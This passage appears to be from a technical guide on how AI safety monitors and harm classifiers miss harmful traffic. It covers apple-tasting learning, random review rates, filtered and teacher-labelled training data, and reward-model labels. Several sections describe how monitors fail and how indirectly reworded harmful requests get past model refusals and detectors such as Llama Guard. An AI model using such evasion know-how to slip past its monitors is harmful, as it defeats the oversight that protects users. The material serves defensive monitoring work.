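Each case has features x and an expected value μ(xᵀβ), where β is a vector of unknown weights and μ is a known increasing function, such as the sigmoid. The label is this value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The learner should accept every case whose expected value is above a cut-off c, and it receives labels only for the cases it accepts. One kind of case, v, makes up a tenth of the traffic and has no features in common with the rest. The learner starts with a random sample that includes n′ cases of this kind. Their expected value is above c by a small amount τ, at most 1/√n′.

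The proof then takes four steps.

1. Because v shares no features with other cases, the learner's estimate for v is just the average of its n′ labels.
2. That average scatters around the true value with a standard deviation of 1/√n′.
3. The true value is at most one standard deviation above the cut-off, so the estimate falls below the cut-off with a probability of at least 1/10.
4. If it does, the learner rejects v and gets no more labels for it. Labels for other cases cannot move the estimate, so the learner rejects v for good and loses τ each time.

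The expected loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, however long the learner runs.

For example, a subgroup might have 25 early samples and a true value 0.1 above the cut-off. The standard deviation of the average is 1/√25 = 0.2, so the true value is half a standard deviation above the cut-off. The estimate then has a 31% chance of landing below the cut-off, in which case the learner never samples the subgroup again. If the learner retrains after every label, the average can also fall below the cut-off later, which raises the total chance to nearly 60%. Starting with 100 samples would cut the initial 31% to 16%, and starting with 400 would cut it to about 2%.

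A monitor's labels are usually yes or no, but much the same thing happens. Suppose a team wants to flag any kind of exchange that is harmful at least 10% of the time, and one kind is harmful 15% of the time. A sample of 25 early examples has a 25% chance of containing two or fewer harmful ones, which would put the estimated rate at 8% or lower. A greedy monitor would then stop flagging that kind.

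The theorem shows that greedy learning can fail, but not how often. Its subgroup shares nothing with other cases, whereas a neural detector's features overlap, so labels for one kind of exchange also raise or lower the scores of others. The loss in each round is also small, because the true value is only just above the cut-off. However, the construction is too favorable to the learner in that the learner starts with a fair sample of every kind of case. A monitor has no early samples of a harm invented after training, and its score for that harm depends entirely on what the harm happens to resemble in the detector's features.

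A team could avoid the trap by reviewing everything for a while and then freezing the model. Jiang and colleagues' guarantee for this approach requires a number of rounds that grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the average loss the team will accept. For their own adaptive method, the number grows as 1/ε². Halving the acceptable loss takes about eight times as many rounds with the frozen model and four times as many with the adaptive one. Freezing also assumes that later traffic resembles the traffic of the review period.

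### Choosing which cases to review

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) gave the problem its usual name. A learner decides from the look of each apple whether to taste it, and finds out whether the apple was good only by tasting it. The paper adapts an ordinary learner to this feedback by overriding some of its rejections at random.

The best review rate balances repeated misses against reviews of harmless cases. Suppose the ordinary learner would make at most M₋ misses while learning the rule if it were told every label, and the team reviews a random share p of unflagged cases. Each of those misses can recur about 1/p times before a review reveals it, which makes M₋/p misses in all. Over T cases, the team also reviews up to pT harmless ones. The sum of the two is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(TM₋). Adding M₊, the learner's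 limit on false alarms, gives M₊ + 2√(TM₋), the bound that *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) quotes from the original work.

With a million cases and M₋ = 10, the best share to review is about 0.3%. In the worst case, the team would review about 3,200 harmless cases and still miss about 3,200 harmful ones, whereas a learner that saw every label would miss 10.

Nobody knows M₋ in advance, so a practical rule has to adjust the review rate as cases come in. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) uses a rule from the apple-tasting literature that reviews a rejected case with probability √((m + 1)/t), where t is the number of cases tasted so far and m is the number of mistakes found. If no mistakes have been found, the rate is 10% after 100 cases and 1% after 10,000. If 24 mistakes had been found in those 10,000 cases, the rate would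 be 5%.

Brantley and colleagues' learner labels text with the help of a crude heuristic, and a second classifier predicts when a human expert would disagree with the heuristic. If that classifier predicts agreement, nobody asks the expert, so the classifier cannot discover whether it was wrong. Brantley and colleagues found they needed to count mistakes separately for each label the heuristic can give, because some labels are far more common than others. A safety team could likewise keep a separate review rate for each category of traffic, so that a long period without mistakes in ordinary chat does not reduce the reviews of chemistry questions, for example.

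Reviewing a constant random share of unflagged cases gives every miss the same chance of review, whatever its score, but the team has to keep paying for the reviews. Lowering the review rate over time makes sense if the rule to be learned stays the same. Attackers change their methods, however, and a team that had gone a year without finding a miss would be reviewing least when a new attack arrived.

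Uncertainty sampling selects the cases the detector is least sure about, usually those with scores nearest to the threshold or to 0.5. It finds borderline misses quickly but never selects misses the detector is confident about. A softer version, which Brantley and colleagues take from earlier work on linear models, reviews a case with probability b/(b + z), where z is the distance from the boundary and b sets the overall rate. This probability falls slowly with distance. A case 12 units from the boundary is about half as likely to be reviewed as one 6 units away. Under the previous section's sigmoid gate, at a temperature of 1, it is about one four-hundredth as likely.

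An upper confidence bound treats uncertainty differently. The method of Jiang and colleagues accepts a case if

μ(xᵀβ̂) + ρ√(xᵀA⁻¹x) > c,

where β̂ is the current estimate of the weights and ρ is a multiplier. The matrix A is the sum of xxᵀ over all the labelled cases, so the square root is large when few labelled cases resemble x. In the example with 25 early samples, it equals 0.2. With ρ = 2, the learner adds 0.4 to its estimate and abandons the subgroup only if the estimate is more than 0.4 below the cut-off. The chance of that at the first decision is 0.6%, instead of 31%. The price is persistence with harmless cases. If the subgroup's value were really 0.1 below the cut-off, the learner would go on reviewing it until it had about 400 labels.

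The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases, but only if a generalised linear model, such as logistic regression, describes the labels correctly. Jiang and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. The method therefore suits a linear probe better than a detector that learns its own features. Even with a probe, the bonus depends on how unfamiliar a case's features are. A harmful exchange whose activations look like those of ordinary harmless traffic gets almost no bonus, because the team has already labelled many similar cases.

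Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, argue that upper confidence bounds are often too cautious in practice and become competitive only over very long runs. They prefer Thompson sampling, which randomly draws one set of weights from those still plausible given the data and then acts as if that set were correct. In the running example, if the estimate were 0.1 below the cut-off with a standard deviation of 0.2, the learner would still review 31% of such cases, because that is how often a random draw would exceed the cut-off. Thompson sampling did better than existing methods on simulated data.

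Their set-up is similar to a monitor's, since a company that screens card payments learns whether a payment was fraudulent by investigating it. They assign a cost of 1 to investigating a genuine payment, l₁₁ to investigating a fraud and l₀₁ to missing one. If the probabilities are right, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to investigate whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 1/(1 + l₀₁ − l₁₁). This threshold is 1% if every investigation costs 1 and a miss costs 100. Exploration adds further investigations to check whether the probabilities are right.

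A team with a full alarm queue will want to know how many unflagged cases it can review. Keswani and colleagues explore in every round but cap the share α of accepted cases that turn out to be wrong. If that share is at most α₀ among the model's own choices, the method can add (α − α₀)/(1 − α) exploratory cases for every case the model accepts. In the team's example from the first section, 440 of 500 alarms were false, so α₀ is 88%. Raising the cap to 90% allows 500 × 0.02/0.10 = 100 exploratory reviews a day. Even if all 100 cases are harmless, 540 of the 600 reviews find nothing harmful, which is exactly 90%. The method lets a team choose which cases to explore, provided that every case keeps some chance of review.

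### When greedy learning is good enough

Jiang and colleagues compared these approaches on ten public data sets. The largest, Adult, holds census records of 48,842 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. The learner trained on 5% of the records, then processed the rest in sequence and received labels only for the people it accepted. Each wrong decision added to its loss the distance between that person's expected value and the cut-off. The expected values came from a model fitted to the entire data set. The table gives the total loss with the cut-off at the 50th percentile. The two columns use different models, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

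| Method | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 239 | 43.5 |
| One-sided epsilon-greedy (accepts at random, at a falling rate) | 212 | 43.5 |
| Margin (lowers the cut-off by an amount that shrinks over time) | 162 | 43.4 |
| Adaptive upper confidence bound | 145 | 42.6 |

With linear regression, the adaptive method cut the greedy learner's loss by about 40%. Lowering the cut-off for everybody, by an amount that shrank over time, achieved about four fifths of that improvement and required no matrix. With logistic regression, which is closer to a real detector, exploration hardly mattered on Adult. On a set of German credit records, the adaptive method reduced the logistic loss from 35.7 to 20.3, but on a set of bank marketing records it was no better than the greedy learner.

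These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of exploration, because the researchers tuned every method except greedy to its best setting, which a team without labels for its rejected cases could not do. The data also differ greatly from a monitor's. Half the people in the Adult test belonged above the cut-off, so a random acceptance was often right, but when only 40 in 999,500 unflagged exchanges are harmful, reviewing one at random will almost never find harm.

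Sculley was more sceptical of random exploration in *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007), which considers spam filtering among other applications. The apple-tasting conversion, which explores at random, used more labels than it needed. Unmodified margin-based learners could do significantly better, even when the class of interest was rare. One-sided feedback could severely impair the Perceptron, an early linear classifier.

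A Perceptron changes its weights only after a mistake. One-sided feedback reveals only its false acceptances, so every change makes it accept less. A margin-based learner also changes its weights after correct decisions that were too close to the boundary. Correct acceptances near the boundary therefore keep moving it outwards, and the learner continues to receive labels for doubtful cases. Sculley describes this as a form of implicit active learning. Cross-entropy has a similar property, since a correctly flagged exchange with p = 0.6 still has a gradient of −0.4.

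Greedy learning is thus most likely to suffice when the starting sample covers every kind of case and the flagged cases share features with the missed ones, so that what the detector learns from the first group also applies to the second. A low threshold also helps because the detector then flags many doubtful cases. A spam filter has most of these advantages, and its users label the mail in their inboxes for free, but a monitor for rare and deliberately disguised harm has few of these advantages. A greedy detector's own records look equally good whether or not greedy learning suffices, so a team has to review at least some unflagged cases at random to find out.

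Raman and colleagues recently proved that if some rule available to the learner labels every case correctly, the number of mistakes under apple tasting either stays bounded, grows in proportion to √T, or grows in proportion to T, where T is the number of cases. With full feedback, growth in proportion to √T is impossible.

The middle pattern arises, for example, when exactly one of infinitely many kinds of exchange is harmful. With full feedback, the learner makes one mistake and then knows which kind it is. Under apple tasting, it must either waste reviews on one harmless kind after another or let the harmful kind recur unseen, and its total number of mistakes grows as √T. If instead every kind but one were harmful, the learner could flag everything until its single false alarm revealed the harmless kind. Feedback from flagged cases is therefore least useful when harm is the exception, as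 it is for most safety detectors.

Raman and colleagues also settled a question that Helmbold and colleagues had left open about learning from labels that contain errors. The learner makes between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT log T) more mistakes than the best available rule, where L is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best non-random learner with full feedback. Learning is therefore still possible with wrong labels, as long as L is finite.

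A team searching stored logs can choose the order in which it examines cases, which these results do not take into account. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) shows that this choice adds a fourth pattern, in which mistakes keep growing but no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. In the example of a single harmful kind, mistakes still grow roughly as the square root of the number of cases, even when the learner chooses the order. All these results describe worst cases for idealised learners, so a team cannot use them to decide how many reviewers to hire. They do suggest that a better order of review cannot replace a large number of reviews when the harm resembles nothing the detector already recognises.

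### How OpenAI sampled its traffic in 2022

OpenAI built an early large system of this kind for its moderation classifier, which flags sexual, hateful, violent and similar content. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023) describes how the company drew a large random sample of its traffic, removed personal information and scored every text with the latest model. It then chose texts for human labelling in three parallel ways. The first selected texts at random, so that part of the training data still resembled real traffic. The second selected from texts that scored above a threshold for some category, and the third took the texts that scored closest to 0.5. The company then reweighted the selection to make it more varied, and it changed the mixture over time.

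Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% involved threatening hate. To test the method, Markov and colleagues trained one model with it and another with purely random samples. Both began with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 texts and the team labelled about 2,000 of them.

| Category | Share of random samples | Share of chosen samples | Ratio |
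|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |

Models trained on the chosen samples improved more in every category. The ratio of 22 measures how rich the labelled samples were in harmful texts, not the share of harmful texts that the system found. If 0.03% of traffic was threatening hate, the 500,000 texts in one round contained about 150 examples, and the chosen 2,000 included about 13 of them. These counts are rough because the 0.03% rate is based on about two texts in the random samples from all three rounds.

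Most of the gain must have come from the two methods that use the model's score, because random selection alone has a ratio of 1. A harmful text that the model scored near zero could reach a labeller only through random selection. OpenAI's checks on its labellers had a similar limit. For each category, auditors re-examined ten texts that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the model had scored above 50%. Neither group could include a harmful text that a labeller had marked as harmless and the model had scored at 50% or below.

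The later system of Cunningham and colleagues depends more on synthetic exchanges and red-team attacks, which reflect harms that somebody has already thought of. Random review of live traffic can reveal other harms, although it may take a long time.

### How long a miss stays hidden

If the team reviews a random share r of unflagged traffic, it will take an average of about 1/(rN) days to find the first example of a kind of miss that occurs N times a day. At a review rate of 0.1%, a kind of miss that occurs ten times a day takes an average of 100 days to find. The team still has a 37% chance of finding no example in 100 days and a 5% chance of finding none in 300. To have a 95% chance of finding one within a month, it would need to review about 1% of unflagged traffic, or 10,000 exchanges a day in the running example.

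If a team reviews a random fraction r of unflagged exchanges, on average 1/r harmful exchanges of a given kind will occur before it finds one, however quickly they occur. At a review rate of 0.1%, that is about 1,000. Random review can therefore limit the harm from repeated misses that each do a little damage, but it is a poor defence where a single miss could be catastrophic.

Using the detector's score to guide review shortens the wait for some misses and lengthens it for others. The table gives the average wait for a kind of miss that occurs ten times a day, assuming about 1,000 reviews a day and most traffic scoring 6 units below the threshold.

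| Rule for choosing reviews | Borderline miss, 0.5 units below | Very confident miss, 12 units below |
|---|---|---|
| Random share of 0.1% | 100 days | 100 days |
| Nearest to the threshold first | First day | Never |
| Probability b/(b + z), with b = 0.006 | 8 days | 200 days |
| Half nearest first, half random | First day | 200 days |

Splitting the budget looks like a sensible default. It gets nearly all the benefit of score-guided review for borderline misses, and it only doubles the time it takes to find confident ones. A team that used the nearest-first rule alone would keep finding new misses and might conclude that its exploration was working well.

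One example is also too few to retrain on. At the same rate, collecting 25 such examples would take 2,500 days. The team can make better use of the first one by searching its stored traffic for similar exchanges and labeling those.

A stronger model can review far more traffic than people can. In Anthropic's cascade, the second classifier examines about 55,000 of every million exchanges. Sending it a random 0.1% of the 945,000 that the probe lets through would add 945 exchanges, an increase of less than 2%. The team would have to record the second classifier's own score for these, because the system's usual verdict gives more than half the weight to the probe, which has already passed them.

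These waiting times assume that the reviewer recognises the harm. If reviewers recognise only half the examples of some kind, the average wait doubles from 100 days to 200. If a kind of harm looks innocent to them, because recognising it requires specialist knowledge or because it shows only across several conversations, more reviews will not reveal it and will add false "harmless" labels to the training set. Markov and colleagues found that vague instructions made labellers fall back on their own judgement and produced inconsistent data, so they met regularly with labellers to go over disputed cases. A model used as the reviewer can miss the same harms as the detector, especially if the developers trained both on the same data.

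Reviewers also mistake harmless exchanges for harmful ones, and when harmful exchanges are rare, these mistakes outnumber the real misses that reviewers find. There are 40 harmful exchanges among the 999,500 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 1,000 contains 0.04 on average. A reviewer who reads 1,000 a day and wrongly calls one harmless exchange in 1,000 harmful will report about one false miss a day and a real one every 25 days. About 96% of the apparent misses would be errors. Without a second opinion, the team would retrain its detector mostly on reviewers' mistakes. Getting a second opinion on every apparent miss takes little time, since there is only about one a day.

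## Finding what filtered training data leaves out

Random review supplies labels from live traffic, but most of a detector's training cases come through some kind of filter. A team may label only texts that contain certain words, or copy its labels from an older detector. If the same filter also shapes the test set, the cases it removes never show up as misses.

### Keyword and score filters

Hate-speech researchers ran into this problem early. Fewer than 3% of tweets are hateful, according to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), so most earlier projects searched for keywords and labelled what they found. The resulting data sets are biased towards those keywords.

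Suppose a safety team does the same, and its keyword filter keeps 60% of harmful exchanges. The trained detector catches 95% of the harmful exchanges that pass the filter and 10% of those the filter removes.

| Harmful exchanges | Number | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a keyword | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| Without a keyword | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 610 | 61% |

The team's test set went through the same filter, so the team measures a recall of 95% when the true figure is 61%. Of the 390 misses, 360 are of a kind the test set cannot contain. Raising recall on the keyword cases from 95% to 99% would lift true recall only to 63.4%, while raising it on the other cases from 10% to 50% would lift true recall to 77% without changing the test result. Even if the team knew that its filter kept 60% of harmful exchanges, it could conclude from the test result alone only that true recall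 lies between 57% and 97%.

A filter based on a model's score works the same way, because the team labels only what the model already scores highly. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, reduced the problem by running ten models on 100 million random tweets and pooling 200 high-scoring tweets from each model for labelling. The pool would still miss hate speech that all ten models scored low, so the researchers also labelled 30,000 tweets chosen at random. The hateful tweets in this random sample were more diverse than those in the training samples.

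*HateDay* (2024), which covers one day of Twitter in several languages, found that academic test sets largely overestimate how well detectors do on random posts. Detectors did better where the targets of hate in academic data matched the real targets, but their performance showed no relationship to the amount of data.

Using a detector to audit a keyword filter is risky. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters that developers use to clean training text, and three detectors for chatbot traffic, on sentences from a public web archive. All four filters passed 257,210 of the sentences. One detector, MD-Judge, placed 2,948 of these in its category for toxic and demeaning text, which three of the filters also target. But few of them may be real misses. Two annotators judged a separate selection of 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3%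 of what the detectors flagged. All three detectors also agreed more closely with one filter, a simple list of sexual words, than with the other three, so they may share the weakness that the audit is meant to find.

### Unflagged cases as negatives

A team that labels unflagged traffic as harmless trains its detector to repeat its past misses, as the gradients in the first section showed. Random traffic is a safer source of harmless examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* used it, along with attack examples labelled by experts. A random sample still contains a few harmful exchanges mislabelled as harmless, but they weren't selected because the detector missed them.

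Positive-unlabelled learning avoids the false labels altogether. It is a family of methods for data in which some cases have a confirmed positive label and the rest have no label. Here the positives are confirmed harmful exchanges, and the methods treat everything else as an unknown mixture. They start from Bayes' rule,

P(harmful | x) = π · h(x) / u(x),

where π is the prevalence, h(x) is how common the features x are among harmful exchanges, and u(x) is how common they are in all traffic. Ordinary traffic reveals u(x). Nobody can observe h(x) directly, so the basic methods replace it with a(x), the frequency of x among the confirmed harmful exchanges. This is valid if every harmful exchange has the same chance of confirmation, whatever its features. The methods also need a value for π.

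Neither condition holds when the labels come from a detector's alarms or a keyword search. For example, a million exchanges might include 100 harmful ones, of which the team has confirmed only the 60 that contain a keyword. Two kinds of exchange, one with keywords and one without, each occur 100 times, and 30 of each kind are harmful.

| Kind of exchange | True share harmful | Share of confirmed cases, a(x) | Estimated share harmful |
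|---|---|---|---|
| With keywords | 30% | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| Without keywords | 30% | 0 of 60 | 0% |

Changing π would change the 50% but not the 0%. The method therefore trains the detector to treat the kind without keywords as harmless, as if the team had labelled it harmless.

More advanced methods correct for uneven selection by weighting each confirmed case by one divided by its chance of being labeled. If nobody ever labels a certain kind of exchange, that chance is zero and the weight is undefined. Random review fixes this by giving every exchange some chance of being labeled. If reviewers see every alarm and a random 0.1% of unflagged exchanges, each harmful exchange found in the random sample counts as 1,000. The estimated number of harmful exchanges is then right on average, but it jumps by 1,000 with each such discovery.

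Yan and colleagues searched for false alarms using positive-unlabelled learning, with the confirmed safe runs as the positives. To correct for the monitor's selection of those runs, they trained a classifier to predict which runs the monitor would flag, and used it to shift the safe examples towards the monitor's decision boundary. They also reduced the penalty on alarms that were plausibly false. When reviewers could check 5% of alarms, the method found 33.3% more false alarms than the best of eight existing methods. A similar gain for misses is unlikely, because around half of the alarms in that study were false, whereas only 40 of the 999,500 unflagged exchanges in the running example are harmful. Shifting examples towards the boundary would also help more with finding borderline misses than with finding those the monitor confidently rated safe.

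### Labels from another detector

A team with plenty of text and no labels often uses an existing detector as a teacher. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a careful version of this. Its developers compared several detectors on an independently labelled benchmark and chose Meta's Llama Guard 3, which had the highest macro-F1 (a score combining precision and recall, averaged over harm categories). Its macro-F1 was only 0.517 out of 1, so even the best of them made many mistakes. They never used the teacher to label the benchmark, because the results would then have measured agreement with the teacher instead of accuracy.

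A benchmark labeled by the teacher can greatly overstate a student's recall. Suppose the teacher catches 70 of 100 harmful exchanges, and the student catches 95% of those 70 and nothing else. The student's recall is 95% on the benchmark, but its true recall is 66.5%. If a better student also catches 10 of the teacher's 30 misses, true recall rises to 76.5%, but the benchmark counts those 10 as false alarms. A team that picks its model by this benchmark will therefore tend to reject a student that catches harmful exchanges its teacher missed.

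Student models do not reliably avoid their teachers' errors. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately, and that this effect grows as the student relies more on the teacher.

Using several classifiers to label training data helps only where they make different mistakes. *SafeDream* (2026), a detector for attacks on chatbots, takes its labels from three classifiers and counts a reply as harmful if at least two flag it. In training, the target is the share of classifiers that flagged the reply, so a harmful reply that only one caught has a target of 1/3 instead of 0. A harmful reply that all three missed has a target of 0, and it is also labeled harmless in the test set, which uses the same two-of-three vote.

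Teacher models can also replace better labels with worse ones. *Protect* (2025), which presents a set of safety classifiers for businesses, used a teacher model to recheck its data. The teacher changed about 21% of the labels, mostly from "failed" to "passed", and *Protect* describes this as removing false positives. That may be right, but if the teacher doesn't recognize some kind of harm, the same step changes correct harmful labels to false harmless ones. A person should check a random sample of the labels changed from "failed" to "passed".

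*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of security research on language models, found that 13.9% of the papers it examined trained models on text generated by other models, and that none of those papers discussed how this can pass on errors.

### Benchmarks of requests that models already refuse

Some test sets leave out the most important cases because of their wording. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that widely used sets of harmful requests rely on overtly negative words. Removing those words raised one set's average success rate against ten models from 3.86% to 87.54%. The sets are also repetitive. In AdvBench, more than 45% of the 520 requests are nearly identical to another request.

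A detector that screens requests matters most when the model behind it would answer them. For *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) put 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, eight times each. When the requests kept their original wording, the model answered only 60 of them even once. The other 91% therefore tested whether detectors catch requests that the model would have refused anyway.

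Karne then had a language model write an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each request. Two people checked 100 of these sets. One judged that the request had stayed the same in 97% of them, and the other in 100%. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version but answered at least one softer version. Two automatic graders judged these answers against the original requests and agreed that at least one answer was harmful for 297 of the 344.

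Seven detectors screened the same requests. Four were text classifiers, two were probes that read Gemma's activations, and one, Latent Guard, compared those activations with averages for harmful and harmless requests. Karne set each threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat messages. The table gives recall on the 307 indirect requests that Gemma refused and the 340 that it answered. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests had a form that the detector did not flag and Gemma answered.

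| Detector | Recall, refused | Recall, answered | Passed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | .26 | .04 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | .55 | .26 | 245 |
| WildGuard | .63 | .47 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | .63 | .55 | 153 |
| Linear probe | .67 | .21 | 270 |
| Attention probe | .71 | .22 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | .66 | .24 | 261 |

The text classifiers caught refused requests between 1.1 and 6.4 times as often as answered ones, a difference that overall recall does not show. Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of the direct versions overall, but only 35% of those that Gemma answered. Even at a 10% false-positive rate, the text classifiers still missed more than a third of the 344 requests on average. At a million exchanges a day, that setting would also produce about 100,000 false alarms.

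The refused and answered groups contain different requests, so some of the gap could arise because the model answers milder requests, which the detectors rightly ignore. But the gap appeared in all three benchmarks and, averaged over the text classifiers, in all eight categories of harm. Comparing versions of the same request avoids the problem entirely, and in that comparison Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. Karne repeated the text classifier test with a second model, Qwen3-32B, and the best classifier failed to flag 195 of 470 such requests. However, that classifier's recall was about the same on refused and answered indirect requests.

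An experiment on Qwen3Guard's activations points to wording as the cause. Karne calculated the average shift in the classifier's activations from indirect to blunt versions of requests, then added that shift while the classifier read indirect requests, leaving the text unchanged. The share of answered requests it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A shift calculated from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. This is one intervention on one classifier, but it suggests that the verdict depends heavily on how bluntly someone asks.

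Teams often run several detectors together, hoping one will catch what another misses. In Karne's tests this barely helped. With each detector's threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the best pair let through 108 of the 344 requests instead of 153. But the pair's combined false-positive rate was 1.8%, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116. When a pair had to stay within 1% overall, the best one let through 163, more than the best single detector. Averaging two detectors' scores beat the best single detector for only one of the 21 pairs, which let through 133. All seven detectors together let through 184.

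Two things reduce the benefit of stacking. The detectors must share one allowance of false alarms, so each needs a stricter threshold, and they tend to miss the same requests. Karne estimated that the best pair would have let through 149 requests instead of 163 if the two detectors' misses had been unrelated. The stricter thresholds alone would therefore have used up nearly all the benefit.

### Retraining on every wording

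Karne next retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197, resetting the threshold each time to flag 1% of the same WildChat messages. The table shows recall on 105 indirect test requests that Gemma answered and average recall on 24 external benchmarks. It also shows false-positive rates on indirectly worded harmless messages and on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words.

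| Training data | Recall, answered | Recall, other benchmarks | False positives, indirect | False positives, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | .24 | .44 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Original requests | .42 | .46 | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Original requests, hard negatives | .04 | .33 | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Harmful requests in three versions | .98 | .64 | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless, three versions each | .89 | .55 | 1.1% | 9.4% |
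| The same, with hard negatives | .91 | .44 | 2.1% | 8.3% |

Training on all three versions of the harmful requests raised recall on answered requests from .24 to .98, but the classifier also learned to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm, and flagged 16.1% of harmless messages with that wording. Adding harmless messages in the same three versions cut this to 1.1%, with recall at .89. The same rewriting method produced the training and test requests, so the rise from .44 to .55 on other benchmarks is better evidence of what a team could expect elsewhere.

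Retraining also made the classifier more likely to flag harmless questions that contain alarming words. A common remedy is to add hard negatives, which are harmless cases that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench, a collection for testing whether models refuse too much. For the classifier trained on both sets of rewrites, this reduced the XSTest rate by only about a point, and recall on other benchmarks fell back to .44. For the classifier trained on the original requests, recall on answered requests fell from .42 to .04. The OR-Bench questions are mostly indirect and close to harmful subjects, so the classifier learned to treat that style as safe.

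Karne got better results by instead writing harmless requests containing alarming words in all three versions, and penalising the classifier for moving its scores on harmless text away from their original values. The XSTest rate fell to 4.8% with recall on answered requests at .88, although recall on requests that use persuasion dropped from .36 to .23. In each of these trials, a style of wording that appeared under only one label became a shortcut for the classifier. A team that adds newly found misses to its training data should therefore also add harmless cases in the same style.

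### Harmful text missing from the underlying model

Developers also remove harmful text before they train the language model on which a detector is built. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the data. Toxicity detection improved steadily as the share rose. Simple probes on the model with the most 4chan text were also more accurate than probes on the model with none, though only by about one percentage point on average.

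Removing a field of knowledge seems to have a different effect. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material. Probes on the filtered models could identify medical text almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as the models grew. But the probes on the filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model learns to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is enough to recognise the missing field but not to tell its parts apart. Toxicity is harder to recognise this way because the same words also occur in harmless text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which removed text related to biological threats, similarly distinguishes knowledge from tendencies such as toxicity, but only as speculation.

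If the medical result carries over, a probe on a model trained without dangerous virology could detect the subject but fail to distinguish a dangerous question from a student's. Its builders would then have to choose between many false alarms and many misses. A probe can't avoid this problem because it reads the deployed model's activations, but developers can avoid it by building a separate text classifier on an unfiltered model that the public never uses.

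### Auditing the filters

An audit starts with a record of every filter between raw traffic and the detector, including those that another organisation applied. For each filter, the team should write down the rule, its version, how many cases went in and came out, and who or what made the labels. Karne's paper, for example, reports dropping 67 of 714 requests, including 29 that the rewriting model had refused. Most of those 29 were about biology, so readers can see that the results provide little evidence about biological threats. Karne also set the thresholds using harmless messages, after excluding conversations that WildChat had flagged as toxic. Real traffic includes harmless conversations that would be flagged this way, so the false-positive rate there may exceed 1%. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from a second public collection.

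A safety team should set aside a random sample of traffic before any filtering, have reviewers label it without seeing the detector's scores, and keep part of it out of training permanently. At a prevalence of 0.01%, 30,000 random exchanges contain only about three harmful ones, so the team can add harmful cases from user reports and incidents, then run all the harmful cases through its keyword filter. If the filter would have dropped 20 out of 50, it probably keeps about 60% of harmful exchanges, and results from tests on filtered data apply only to those.

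Finally, the team should report recall separately for each source of cases. The Gemini study did this for detectors that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The table shows the share of attacks that each of three detectors missed. The last column is the study's overall error, which weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses.

| Detector | Short prompts | Very long prompts | Several turns | Overall error |
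|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 3.5% |
| Same type, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 9% | 6% | 14% | 2.0% |

The first probe misses nearly nine in ten attacks in very long prompts, but the overall error barely shows this. Once the developers saw the gap, they could close it by training on long prompts, at 22 times the cost, or by changing the probe's design.

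Harm categories need the same treatment. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested a range of detectors on plainly worded harmful questions. Llama Guard 4 caught 87% of the questions about fraud but 43% of those about privacy. LLM Guard caught none in nine of eleven categories. Each category had only about 30 questions, so every rate should be reported with the number of cases. A detector that catches 10% of a category would have about a 4% chance of catching none of 30.

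## Renewing the labels of a reward model

For a reward model, a miss is a bad output that it scores as acceptable. Its training data are also filtered, because raters compare only outputs that the policy has produced. The filter changes during training because developers use the reward model's scores to update the policy. A scoring error therefore affects which outputs the policy produces next, and so which errors raters can find.

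### Fitting scores to comparisons

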